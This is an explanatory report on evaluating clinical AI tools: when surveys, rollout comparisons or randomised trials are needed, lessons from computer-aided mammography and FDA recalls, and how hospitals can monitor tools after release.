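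Good design can reduce the bias, and checks like Kaiser's on patients who never triggered an alert can help reveal it. Confounding is also less of a concern when the expected effect is large. If an AI scribe halved the time doctors spent on each note, a difference in typing speed between users and non-users would be unlikely to explain the reduction.

Another argument for a trial is that better work by clinicians may not help patients, as in Kenya and in the British chest X-ray trial. Wiens complains that studies often ask only whether clinicians find a tool helpful. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a similar gap in tools for the public. In a study of 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, language models performed well alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less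 accurately than those who used their usual sources. Some users left out information or ignored good advice, and some models misread what users wrote.

Even a trial may not show whether a tool improves outcomes that matter to patients. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of diabetes trials had an outcome important to patients as their main measure. If earlier research has shown that a step in care helps patients, evidence that the tool makes clinicians take that step more often may be enough for a buyer, even without a direct measure of health.

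Once a tool has spread, a harm too small for one hospital to notice can add up across a country, and by the time researchers find the harm, hospitals may depend on the tool. Computer-aided mammography is a test case for both concerns, because it spread through the United States before large studies had measured its effect.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002. Its use then spread rapidly despite sparse evidence that it made readings more accurate, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

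Fenton, Taplin and Carney gave an early warning in 2007 with a study of 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with the software and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

A radiologist might not notice three more false alarms per 100 healthy women, but among a million healthy women that would mean 30,000 more. Joshua Fenton, who led the study, regretted that the software had spread so widely "before we are certain of its benefits" (Health Imaging, *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*).

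Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that a radiology group led by Gromet found the software helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. Gromet argued that most US practices could not afford a second reader and that the software offered a comparable benefit. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial, with 31,057 women, that tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers. But a practice that would have used one reader anyway needed to know whether that reader did better with the software than without it.

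Lehman and colleagues addressed that question with far more data, comparing 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it. The readings came from 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Neither sensitivity nor specificity differed. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found more in situ cancers with the software but no more invasive ones. According to the Kaiser institute, the software was adding $400 million a year to the national cost of mammography.

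This history partly supports the argument about small harms. The extra false alarms in the 2007 study did not reappear in the larger one, so the figure of 30,000 may not apply to later use. But the cost did add up, and some of the additional in situ diagnoses probably led to treatment the women did not need.

The software also proved hard to remove. Eight years after the first warning, Fenton was still asking Congress to end Medicare's coverage of it, according to MDedge. Radiologists could have switched it off without disrupting their work, but Medicare's payments gave practices a reason to keep it, and until 2015 practices could also cite conflicting studies.

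A hospital can create a similar problem for itself by cutting the staff whose work a tool takes over. UW Health cut most of its human scribes as it expanded its AI scribe, so going back would mean hiring scribes again. Regulation can also spread the problem from one product to another. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of 510(k) clearances.

The two American studies that counted against the software were not randomised. Facilities and radiologists with the software may have differed from those without it, so the studies do not prove that it cannot help. Fenton still found them convincing enough to call for an end to public funding, and he asked for "large-sample assessments" of future technologies without insisting on randomisation. The episode therefore supports measuring a tool's effect before paying for it nationally more strongly than it supports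 requiring a randomised trial of every tool.

### Recalls of AI devices without clinical validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), as would be expected if missing evidence led to faulty products. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of these came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

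The association between validation and recalls may not be causal. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6), a stronger association than the one with validation. Such companies may sell more units, which makes faults more likely to be found. A recall also depends on someone noticing a fault and reporting it, so a careful company can have more recalls than a careless one. Lee and colleagues took validation status from public FDA summaries, which may omit tests that companies carried out, and counted software fixes only if companies had labelled them as recalls.

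The kind of product matters as well. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices:

| Type of device | Recalled |
|---|---|
| No clinical performance study | 17 of 218 (7.8%) |
| Clinical performance study | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| No information about a study | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) |
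| Software alone | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one. Ren and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the risk for one typical radiology device. Its estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, a ratio of only 1.3, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. For devices with no information about a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

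That drop suggests that much of the raw gap comes from differences between products. But the model may also have removed part of a real effect. It adjusted for faults reported after release, which poor testing could cause, and it pulled weak associations towards zero to avoid false findings among more than 30 variables.

Even a proven link between a lack of reported validation and more recalls would not show that devices need randomised trials, because Lee and colleagues counted tests on past records as validation. Among the recalled devices, those tested on past records averaged 1.9 recalls and those tested prospectively averaged 2.0, compared with 3.4 for devices with no reported validation.

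Tinglong Dai, a member of Lee's team, said regulators could require human studies before sale or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). A hospital could similarly sign a contract under which the licence ends after a year unless the vendor has produced the agreed evidence.

### Arguments against requiring a trial for every tool

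#### Models change before trials end

Fosset and colleagues argue that a trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time the model may be out of date. Medical definitions can also change in that time. In 2016, international experts replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ failure. In a sepsis trial under way at the time, the definition of the main outcome would have changed partway through.

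This objection is stronger for some products than for others. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) observe in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that few hospitals update a deployed model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model seven years after its release. Trials can also be fairly quick. The 65 trials of prediction tools in the review *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* lasted a median of 12 months, though half took place at a single centre and the median sample was only 435 people.

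Some findings also still apply after the model is updated. In the British chest X-ray trial, hospitals probably lacked the capacity to act on faster results, and patients would face the same queue for CT scans with a more accurate model.

For products that change often, Fosset and colleagues recommend an adaptive platform trial. The organisers write one master protocol with rules for adding and dropping versions. Some patients or clinics get usual care, and others get version 1.0. When version 1.1 is released, the organisers add a group that gets it, and they drop version 1.0 once it is no longer relevant. They analyse the results at planned intervals and can stop the tool for a group of patients who seem to be doing worse. This design avoids the need for a new trial with each update, but it does not make small effects easier to detect. Each version still needs enough patients of its own,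 unless the analysts assume that successive versions work equally well.

Rosenthal and colleagues go further and propose what they call dynamic deployment, in which a language model would keep learning after launch from new data and user feedback. The hospital would evaluate the whole system, including the users, their training and the screen design, while all of these changed. As a precedent, they cite early-stage drug trials that use the results so far to decide how to treat the next patients, a method more than 30 years old.

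Dynamic deployment can show a benefit only if it includes a control group, which the proposal allows but does not require. Without one, a hospital can see results getting better or worse but cannot tell how patients would have done without the AI. Fosset and colleagues describe a further risk from continual learning. Suppose a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat high-risk patients early, and more of them survive. A model that retrains on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act with no human involved.

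#### Rare outcomes need very large trials

The Kenyan trial would have needed about 66,000 patients to detect a plausible fall in treatment failures. This is a real obstacle, but rollout comparisons need at least as many patients to detect the same effect, and they must also deal with confounding. Hospital records make it easier to include that many patients, but a randomised rollout can use the same records.

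#### Results may not transfer

Fosset and colleagues describe an eye-screening system that matched specialists on past images and then struggled in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images. A trial at a well-equipped hospital could mislead other buyers in the same way.

Mukundan and colleagues reply that a successful trial supports a claim about only one intervention, one outcome and one setting. If doctors diagnose better with an AI tool, the result applies to doctors using the tool, not to the tool alone, because the doctors may have corrected its mistakes. Similarly, a trial in which AI summaries save time does not show that the summaries preserve the clinical meaning of the original records.

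*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such limits. For the Kenyan trial, it would read roughly: among patients at Penda's clinics, assigning clinicians to AI Consult multiplied the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), compared with the same record system without it, and any claim about other clinics needs more evidence.

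A buyer can sometimes adjust a trial's result to its own circumstances. Suppose an alert prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 patients on wards with a rapid response nurse and none on other wards. If 75% of the trial's patients were on wards with such a nurse, the average effect was 3 per 1,000. At a hospital where only 25% are, the expected effect is:

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1 per 1,000

Researchers call this transportability analysis. It works only if the trial reports its results by group and the buyer knows which differences between sites matter. Surveys and rollout comparisons from other hospitals have the same transfer problem, so it is no reason to prefer them to a trial.

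#### Delay has costs

If a tool works, patients who wait for it lose the benefit, and Rosenthal and colleagues worry that most advances in medical AI never reach patients. But faster access helps only if the tool works, so the expected harm from delay depends on how likely that is.

Take a clinic network with 100,000 patients a year and a tool with an even chance of being good or bad. A good tool prevents 4 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and a bad one causes 2. If the network adopts the tool everywhere, it can expect to prevent this many failures a year:

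100,000 × (0.5 × 0.004 − 0.5 × 0.002) = 100

If it instead gives the tool to a random half of its patients for a year, it can expect to prevent 50 failures in that year. It then keeps the tool only if the tool is good, and can expect to prevent 200 failures a year (100,000 × 0.5 × 0.004). Compared with adopting the tool for all patients immediately, the trial is expected to prevent 50 fewer failures in the first year and 100 more in every later year, so it makes up the shortfall within six months of ending.

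The calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which requires a large network, and that the tool stays in use. If a new model made the result worthless after three months, the trial would have lost more than it gained. The gain from a trial would also be much smaller for a tool that is very likely to help and very unlikely to harm.

#### Low-risk tools may not justify the expense

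Khan and colleagues think that INTERNIST-1, an early program that suggested possible diagnoses, did not need a randomised trial, because it replaced a search the doctor would otherwise have made in the medical literature. They consider a trial essential for software that decides which scans a professional will look at, because a mistake could keep a patient from getting care.

The distinction is useful, but tools that only inform can still do harm. Clinicians asked for advice from the first version of AI Consult and were free to reject it, yet when the advice was harmful, their notes often contained part of it.

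Paperwork is also a common example of a low-risk use. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, call documentation potentially low-risk. One member of their team is from Heidi Health, which sells an AI scribe. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", which turns a suspicion into a fact. They cite a study of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 42% of the summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low.

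A buyer should therefore check a sample of a tool's outputs before accepting that it is low-risk. This costs far less than a trial. Wiens worries that, in the longer term, scribes may change how doctors think about a case and how students learn to do so. A two-month trial would be unlikely to detect such changes, so this concern is a better reason for long-term research than for delaying every purchase.

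### Randomised rollouts and small clinics

Many of these objections apply more to conventional trials than to randomised rollouts, which use the introduction of a tool as the experiment. Fosset and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial of software that predicted which cancer patients were at high risk of dying. The software, together with prompts to doctors, led to more conversations with high-risk patients about their goals for care. The trial measured the combined effect of the predictions and prompts, which a hospital would also adopt together.

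Small clinics usually cannot evaluate a tool this way. A practice with one site has no other site for comparison, and few of its patients will have any serious outcome. Fosset and colleagues recommend an oversight team with a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient representative, but a rural practice may employ only the clinician. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that continuous evaluation requires investment in data systems, and that patient outcomes are the hardest data to collect.

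This is a strong objection to making every buyer run its own trial, but it does not make the evidence from a small clinic's early use any better. A small clinic can join a trial that a university, insurer or health service runs across many practices. It can also rely on a trial from clinics like its own and check the tool's accuracy on local patients. If neither is possible, it can use only tools whose mistakes its staff can see and correct, and wait for evidence on the others.

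### A decision table

The table below combines the evidence and arguments above, and no regulator has adopted it. "Survey" here always includes a check of the tool's outputs.

| Test | A survey is enough | A rollout comparison is enough | A trial is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Users find their work easier | Staff save time or carry out a specific step more often | Patients do better, or software can replace a clinician's decision |
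| Can users see errors before patients are affected? | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Severity of an error that gets through | Limited | Moderate | Severe |
| Reversibility | Easy to stop, and easy to correct mistakes | Possible to stop at some cost | Lasting harm, or no practical way back |
| Expected effect | Matters little, since the claim is about experience | Large compared with the likely bias | Small compared with the likely bias |

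A buyer should start with what the tool is claimed to do, because that sets the minimum evidence needed. The buyer may need more evidence than that, but never less, depending on how easily errors would be noticed, how severe they could be and whether the harm could be reversed. For example, a tool sold only as a convenience still needs more than a survey if an unnoticed error could kill someone.

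A rollout comparison could be enough to decide on adoption if the tool's effect is much larger than the comparison's likely bias, which a placebo analysis can roughly estimate. If that analysis finds a 5% "effect" where none exists, a real effect of 6% could not be distinguished from bias, but one of 40% probably could.

Sometimes a trial will be needed, according to the table, but impossible to run. When the evidence isn't enough to support a claim, Mukundan and colleagues suggest permitting a narrower use, gathering more evidence or withdrawing the claim.

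### Three tools

| Test | AI scribe, notes only | Sepsis alert | Prescription renewal with sample checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Less tiring paperwork | Fewer deaths | Safe renewals without a physician; patients keep taking their medicines |
| Visible errors | Most, if the doctor reads the draft | False alarms, but not missed cases | Only those in the sample |
| Severity | Usually limited | Severe | Depends on the drug |
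| Reversibility | Easy, unless the hospital has cut staff | Easy to switch off, but deaths are final | Easy to stop, but some harm may last |
| Expected effect | Moderate on exhaustion, small on time | Probably small | Unknown |
| Evidence to ask for | Survey and a check of notes | Randomised rollout | Full physician review first, then a trial |

A hospital that wants an AI scribe only to make paperwork less tiring can decide using a survey and a check of the notes. If it expects to pay for the scribe by booking more patients, the scribe must also save time. The measured time savings are small, so in that case the hospital needs logged data with a control group.

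Staff who use a sepsis alert see its false alarms but may never learn which patients it missed, so their opinion of it is a poor guide to its safety. Showing that the alert reduces deaths requires a randomised trial, preferably across several hospitals. Deaths are common among very ill patients, so the trial need not be enormous. To detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%, it would need about 2,600 flagged patients per group, before any increase for clustering. A hospital that claims only that the alert speeds up antibiotic treatment could use a good rollout comparison, provided it also counts unnecessary treatment.

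Doctronic's pilot for prescription renewals in Utah falls between a trial before launch and immediate autonomy, with full physician review for the first 250 patients and sample checks planned after that.

Reviewing 250 patients is a sensible start but weak evidence of safety. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%. If the 250 were spread evenly over three types of drug, it could be as high as 3.6% for each type. In the early results, however, the company's physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals the system recommended. Some of those disagreements may reflect caution about harmless cases, so Utah should ask what the physicians objected to and how much harm each renewal could have done.

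A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may be inclined to agree with it. Utah could ask physicians to decide a random share of cases before seeing the recommendation, which would give a fairer measure of agreement. It could then reduce physician review one type of drug at a time, starting with the safest.

A fairly inexpensive trial could test the company's argument that easier renewals keep people taking their medicines. Utah could randomly offer eligible patients either the AI service or the usual renewal process, then use pharmacy records to see who kept collecting their medicines. The trial would need about 1,250 patients per group to detect a rise from 70% to 75% in the share who did. Because the software handles each patient separately, the state would not need to randomise whole clinics. The trial would still be too small to detect rare injuries, so the state would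 have to keep monitoring for them after physicians stopped checking every case.

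## What to monitor after release

A clinical AI tool can pass every test before launch and still fail later, because the hospital's patients, equipment, staff and software keep changing. It might stop receiving scans from one machine, or it might stay accurate while overworked nurses dismiss its alerts. No single measure would reveal both problems, so a hospital needs several kinds of monitoring.

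*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) is the Royal College of Radiologists' step-by-step guide for British hospitals that use AI on medical images. It groups the checks under people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). The guidance does not cover language models, but much of it applies to them too.

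Monitoring starts with a register of the tools in use. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to list software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images that use ionising radiation, with its current version and year of installation. The radiologists suggest listing other AI devices as well. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an evidence summary from the Australian state of New South Wales, adds the people responsible for each tool, its authorised users and the date of its last review. One named person should run the monitoring and report regularly to the clinical director.

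### The layers of a monitoring plan

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each hospital to decide how often to check its tools, and advises more frequent checks for riskier ones. The intervals and reviewers in this table are suggestions for a tool of moderate risk.

| Layer | What to record | How often | Who reviews it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and technical faults | Cases received and rejected, missing values, failed runs, delays, software version | Daily, automatically | IT staff and the person in charge of the tool | Wrong answers from a tool that runs normally |
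| Accuracy on a judged sample | Clinicians' verdicts on random outputs, including cases the tool did not flag | Monthly at first, then quarterly | Clinicians who did not treat the patient | Rare errors, and errors the reviewers would also make |
| Use and overrides | How often staff open, accept, change or reject the output, and why | Monthly | Clinical lead | Whether the staff or the tool was right |
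| Workload | Alerts per shift, response times, extra tests and referrals, staff comments | Monthly | Department managers | Whether the extra work helps patients |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, complications, delayed diagnoses, incident reports | Quarterly, but incidents at once | Patient safety committee | The tool's own effect, unless there is a comparison group |
| Subgroup differences | The measures above, by age, sex, ethnicity, site and equipment | Every six months | Patient safety committee, with a statistician | Groups that are very small or that nobody records |
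| Skill without the tool | Clinicians' results on cases they handle without AI | Every six months | Head of training | Skills that nobody tests |

### Inputs and technical faults

Checks on a tool's inputs are easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer for each patient. If a laboratory switched from reporting creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, every value would become about 88 times larger. A daily chart of the inputs would show the jump the next morning, long before anyone could count missed diagnoses.

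Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* and found many methods for monitoring inputs. They warn that a change in inputs has no predictable relation to a change in accuracy. The average age of patients may rise without making the tool less accurate, and a new treatment can make its predictions wrong even when every input looks normal. Charts of single inputs can also miss a change in how inputs combine, such as more patients with both low blood pressure and a fast pulse. An unexplained change in inputs is a reason to check accuracy sooner.

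Input checks are especially useful when the true outcome takes weeks to appear. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a live model that predicted which cancer patients would visit an emergency department within 30 days. The team watched "leading indicators" of the model's health while it waited for each 30-day period to end. Teams can also track an earlier outcome. One source in the review by Andersen and colleagues suggests using deaths within five days to monitor a model that predicts deaths within 30 days.

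#### Patients the tool was not built for

The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical case in which a tool causes harm without misreading a scan. An emergency department uses AI to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is approved only for adults, but children's scans go to the same list. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan but does not report it, assuming the AI will. The tool does not assess the scan, and the radiologist finds the bleed in the child's brain several hours later.

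An audit of the tool's accuracy would have missed this because the tool produced no result for the child's scan. The hospital needed to count the scans that reached the list without an AI assessment and ask staff what they thought the tool covered. In the example, the department keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list.

The guidance cites a finding that suitability for children is unclear for 41% of AI devices in radiology, so such confusion is plausible. The guidance advises hospitals to ask the supplier to confirm in writing which patients and uses the supplier has validated the tool for.

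### Accuracy on a judged sample

The Royal College of Radiologists also sets out an example audit for a tool that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. It begins with a silent run:

1. Search the radiologists' reports for the word "pneumothorax", leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
2. Match each report to the AI's result for the same X-ray.
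3. Have an expert radiologist settle the cases where the two disagree.
4. Calculate the enhanced detection rate, which is the number of confirmed cases that only the AI found divided by all confirmed cases.
5. Repeat the audit after launch, and check whether emergency doctors recognise more cases before the radiologist's report arrives.

Suppose there are 200 confirmed cases, the reports missed 12 of them, and the AI flagged 9 of those 12. The enhanced detection rate is 9/200, or 4.5%. The real gain after launch will probably be smaller, because radiologists may dismiss some correct flags.

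A hospital without software to search its reports can review only the X-rays that the AI marked as positive. That gives the positive predictive value but cannot reveal the cases the AI missed.

Even the fuller audit treats a result as correct whenever the AI and the report agree, so it cannot find a pneumothorax that both missed. This problem grows after launch, because radiologists who have seen the AI's result may defer to it. A hospital can reduce it by asking a second radiologist to read a small random sample of X-rays without seeing the AI's result, including some on which the AI and the report agreed.

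Hospitals can notice a change without an expert verdict on every case, as long as they use the same method each time. In the guidance's example, disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, so the department reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely.

### Use, overrides and workload

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change the tool's output. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes override rates among the measures to track after launch, but like how much clinicians edit scribe notes, the rate is hard to interpret alone. Staff may override a tool often because its output is bad or because they are too busy to read it.

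Reviewers can find out why by reading a sample of both rejected and accepted outputs. In the Kenyan trial, this kind of review showed that clinicians often underused good advice. People can also rely too much on a machine's answer, which is called automation bias. A radiology monitoring project included in El Arab and colleagues' review of 18 studies documented a probable case.

A clinician's approval is a weak safeguard against errors if the tool produces more recommendations than the clinician has time to examine. The hospital should track the total number of alerts, the number per person, and the work that follows them. Two extra follow-up scans a day, for example, add up to more than 700 a year. Short staff surveys can pick up frustration or confusion that the software's logs do not record.

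### Subgroup differences

A serious failure in a small group barely changes the overall figures. Suppose 5% of the patients with a disease belong to one group, and the tool's sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to 60%. Sensitivity across the whole hospital then falls by only 1.5 percentage points.

Public documents often give buyers little information about which patient groups a device may work less well for. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 FDA approval documents, of which only 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity and 81.6% did not report their age. Missing data does not prove that a device works worse for any group, but it means hospitals have to check for themselves.

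Hospitals should monitor how a tool's performance varies with equipment as closely as they monitor how it varies with patients' characteristics. One team in the review of 18 studies linked differences in false positives to the make of the scanner and to flaws in the images. A single hospital may have too few patients to compare ethnic groups or levels of deprivation reliably, so the Royal College of Radiologists recommends joining national or multi-hospital projects for those analyses.

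### Why patient outcomes can mislead

Hospitals care most about outcomes, but a prediction that changes treatment also changes the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Without an alert, 400 of them would have a drop. The alert prompts staff to treat all 1,000 early, which halves their risk, so only 200 (20%) have one.

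The model now looks wrong because it predicted 40% and the hospital observed 20%. Its positive predictive value has also halved. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. A hospital that did not account for the effect of treatment might switch off an alert that had protected 200 patients.

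If *r* is the risk without the alert, *a* the share of flagged patients whom staff treat because of it, and *e* the fraction by which treatment cuts the risk, then:

observed risk = *r* × (1 − *a* × *e*)

If every flagged patient is treated, the observed risk is 0.4 × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 20%. If staff tire of the alerts and treat only half the flagged patients, the observed risk rises to 30%. The model then appears to have improved because the observed risk is closer to its prediction, even though 100 more patients have had a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Balcarcel and his team therefore recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice.

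#### A harmful model can look accurate

A prediction of a poor outcome can lead clinicians to withhold care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it uses a model to select those likely to live longest. These tend to be patients with slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

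Some invented figures show the effect. Each group has 100 patients, and before the model everyone gets radiotherapy:

| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the launch had gone well.

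van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and doctors who strictly follow the model's threshold. In the same setting, they show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed outcomes at all, so it is useless for guiding treatment. Stable accuracy is therefore not a sufficient goal for a tool that is meant to change care.

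It helps to check whether patients did better or worse than predicted. Flagged patients in the blood pressure example did better than the model predicted, while the patients who lost radiotherapy did worse. Such a difference suggests but doesn't prove that the tool affected outcomes, because other changes in care can also affect them.

Retraining the model on the new records can make either problem worse. Balcarcel and his team describe a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, just below the 10% cut-off for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The patients don't receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. Successful treatment can also distort retraining, as in the earlier example of a sepsis alert that stops flagging high-risk patients.

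Tools that detect something already present are less affected by this problem. Treating a cancer does not change whether it was visible on last month's scan. But a flagged scan is more likely to lead to a biopsy than an unflagged one, so a hospital may confirm the tool's correct alarms and never learn about the cancers it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged scans helps find them.

#### Modelling the treatment

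Analysts can estimate what would have happened to flagged patients under a specified treatment policy, such as no early treatment. One method is to weight patients, as in comparisons of users and non-users during a rollout. If doctors left only one in ten of the sickest patients untreated, each untreated patient in that group would count ten times.

Nobody loses access to the alert under this approach, but it requires complete records of who got which treatment, when and why. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues doubt that this is realistic in most cases, because hospitals can rarely tell how much a score influenced a doctor's decision (*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, 2024).

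#### Withholding some alerts at random

Chislett and colleagues favour a hold-out set, a group of patients whose risk scores the system hides from clinicians. Clinicians can still give these patients any treatment, but the score does not influence the decision. Comparing the hidden scores with these patients' outcomes shows how accurate the model is, and comparing their outcomes with those of other patients shows how the alerts affect outcomes.

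In the blood pressure example, a hospital could hide the alerts for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients. About 40 of the 100 would have a drop in blood pressure, compared with 20 if staff had seen the alerts. The hospital would learn that the model was right, though with only 100 patients the 95% confidence interval for the rate of drops would run from about 30% to 50%. Hiding the alerts would also lead to about 20 preventable events, and this number would be higher if the alerts were more effective.

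The researchers defend this on the ground that patients as a whole benefit from a model that stays accurate. They compare ways of choosing the group:

- **Random patients:** the results represent everyone, but people in the same ward get different care, usually without being asked.
- **Random hospitals or areas:** each doctor can treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where people live, and the chosen hospitals may not be typical.
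- **Volunteers:** patients keep their choice, but those who volunteer may differ from the rest, so a model retrained on their data may suit others less well.

Hiding the score for a hold-out set of patients may be unjustifiable where doing so could seriously harm them, even if they consent. A hold-out set is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alert helps. An ethics board should review the plan. Once good evidence shows that the alert saves lives, the hospital should look for another way to check it.

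### Clinicians' skill without the tool

Clinicians who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. This matters when the software fails, when a patient falls outside its intended use, or when someone has to recognise that its answer is wrong.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The date of the examination then determined whether doctors used the AI, so they still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

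The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than before the centres introduced it, which suggests the patients or working conditions had changed. The study also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, over a short time, so it cannot show whether the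 loss would last or whether trainees would learn less well.

The finding is still a good reason to measure skill. A department can have clinicians read a set of stored images without AI before launch, then repeat the test every six months with sets of similar difficulty. Stored images put no patient at risk, but people may try harder in a test than in routine work. Ordinary cases read during a software outage give more realistic results, but there may be few of them. Trainees need separate results, because a department-wide average could hide their lack of progress.

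### An agent built into a hospital record system

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Canvas Medical monitors Hyperscribe, a language-model agent in its electronic record system. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns it into entries in the patient's chart, including diagnoses and medication orders. The company combines three sources of information, because each can reveal faults that the others miss.

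The team tests each new version on 823 stored cases, 736 of them from real visits. Each version produced ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria, with two working independently on each case, and software applies the criteria to the notes.

Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to the agent's instructions and data format, all scored 83% to 84%. Nearly all the improvement came with the fifth version, when the team moved to newer underlying models. Even then, a quarter of the notes scored 81% or lower.

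**Live feedback.** Users sent 107 comments between September and December 2025. One user reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Others complained about the recording controls, a problem that tests on stored transcripts could not have revealed. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December.

That fall is encouraging but weak evidence, since these percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The comments came from early users who chose to write, so they can reveal serious faults but not how often notes are wrong. The team's examples of complex problems include "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause. Information from one patient in another's chart could be dangerous no matter how high the median score is.

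**Technical checks.** In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note ran into an error, but automatic retries brought the final success rate to 99.6%. A hospital should record both the initial error rate and the final success rate, because retries can hide a growing fault until they no longer fix it. Hyperscribe logs each stage of its work, so engineers can see whether a mistake began in the transcript, its interpretation or the chart entry.

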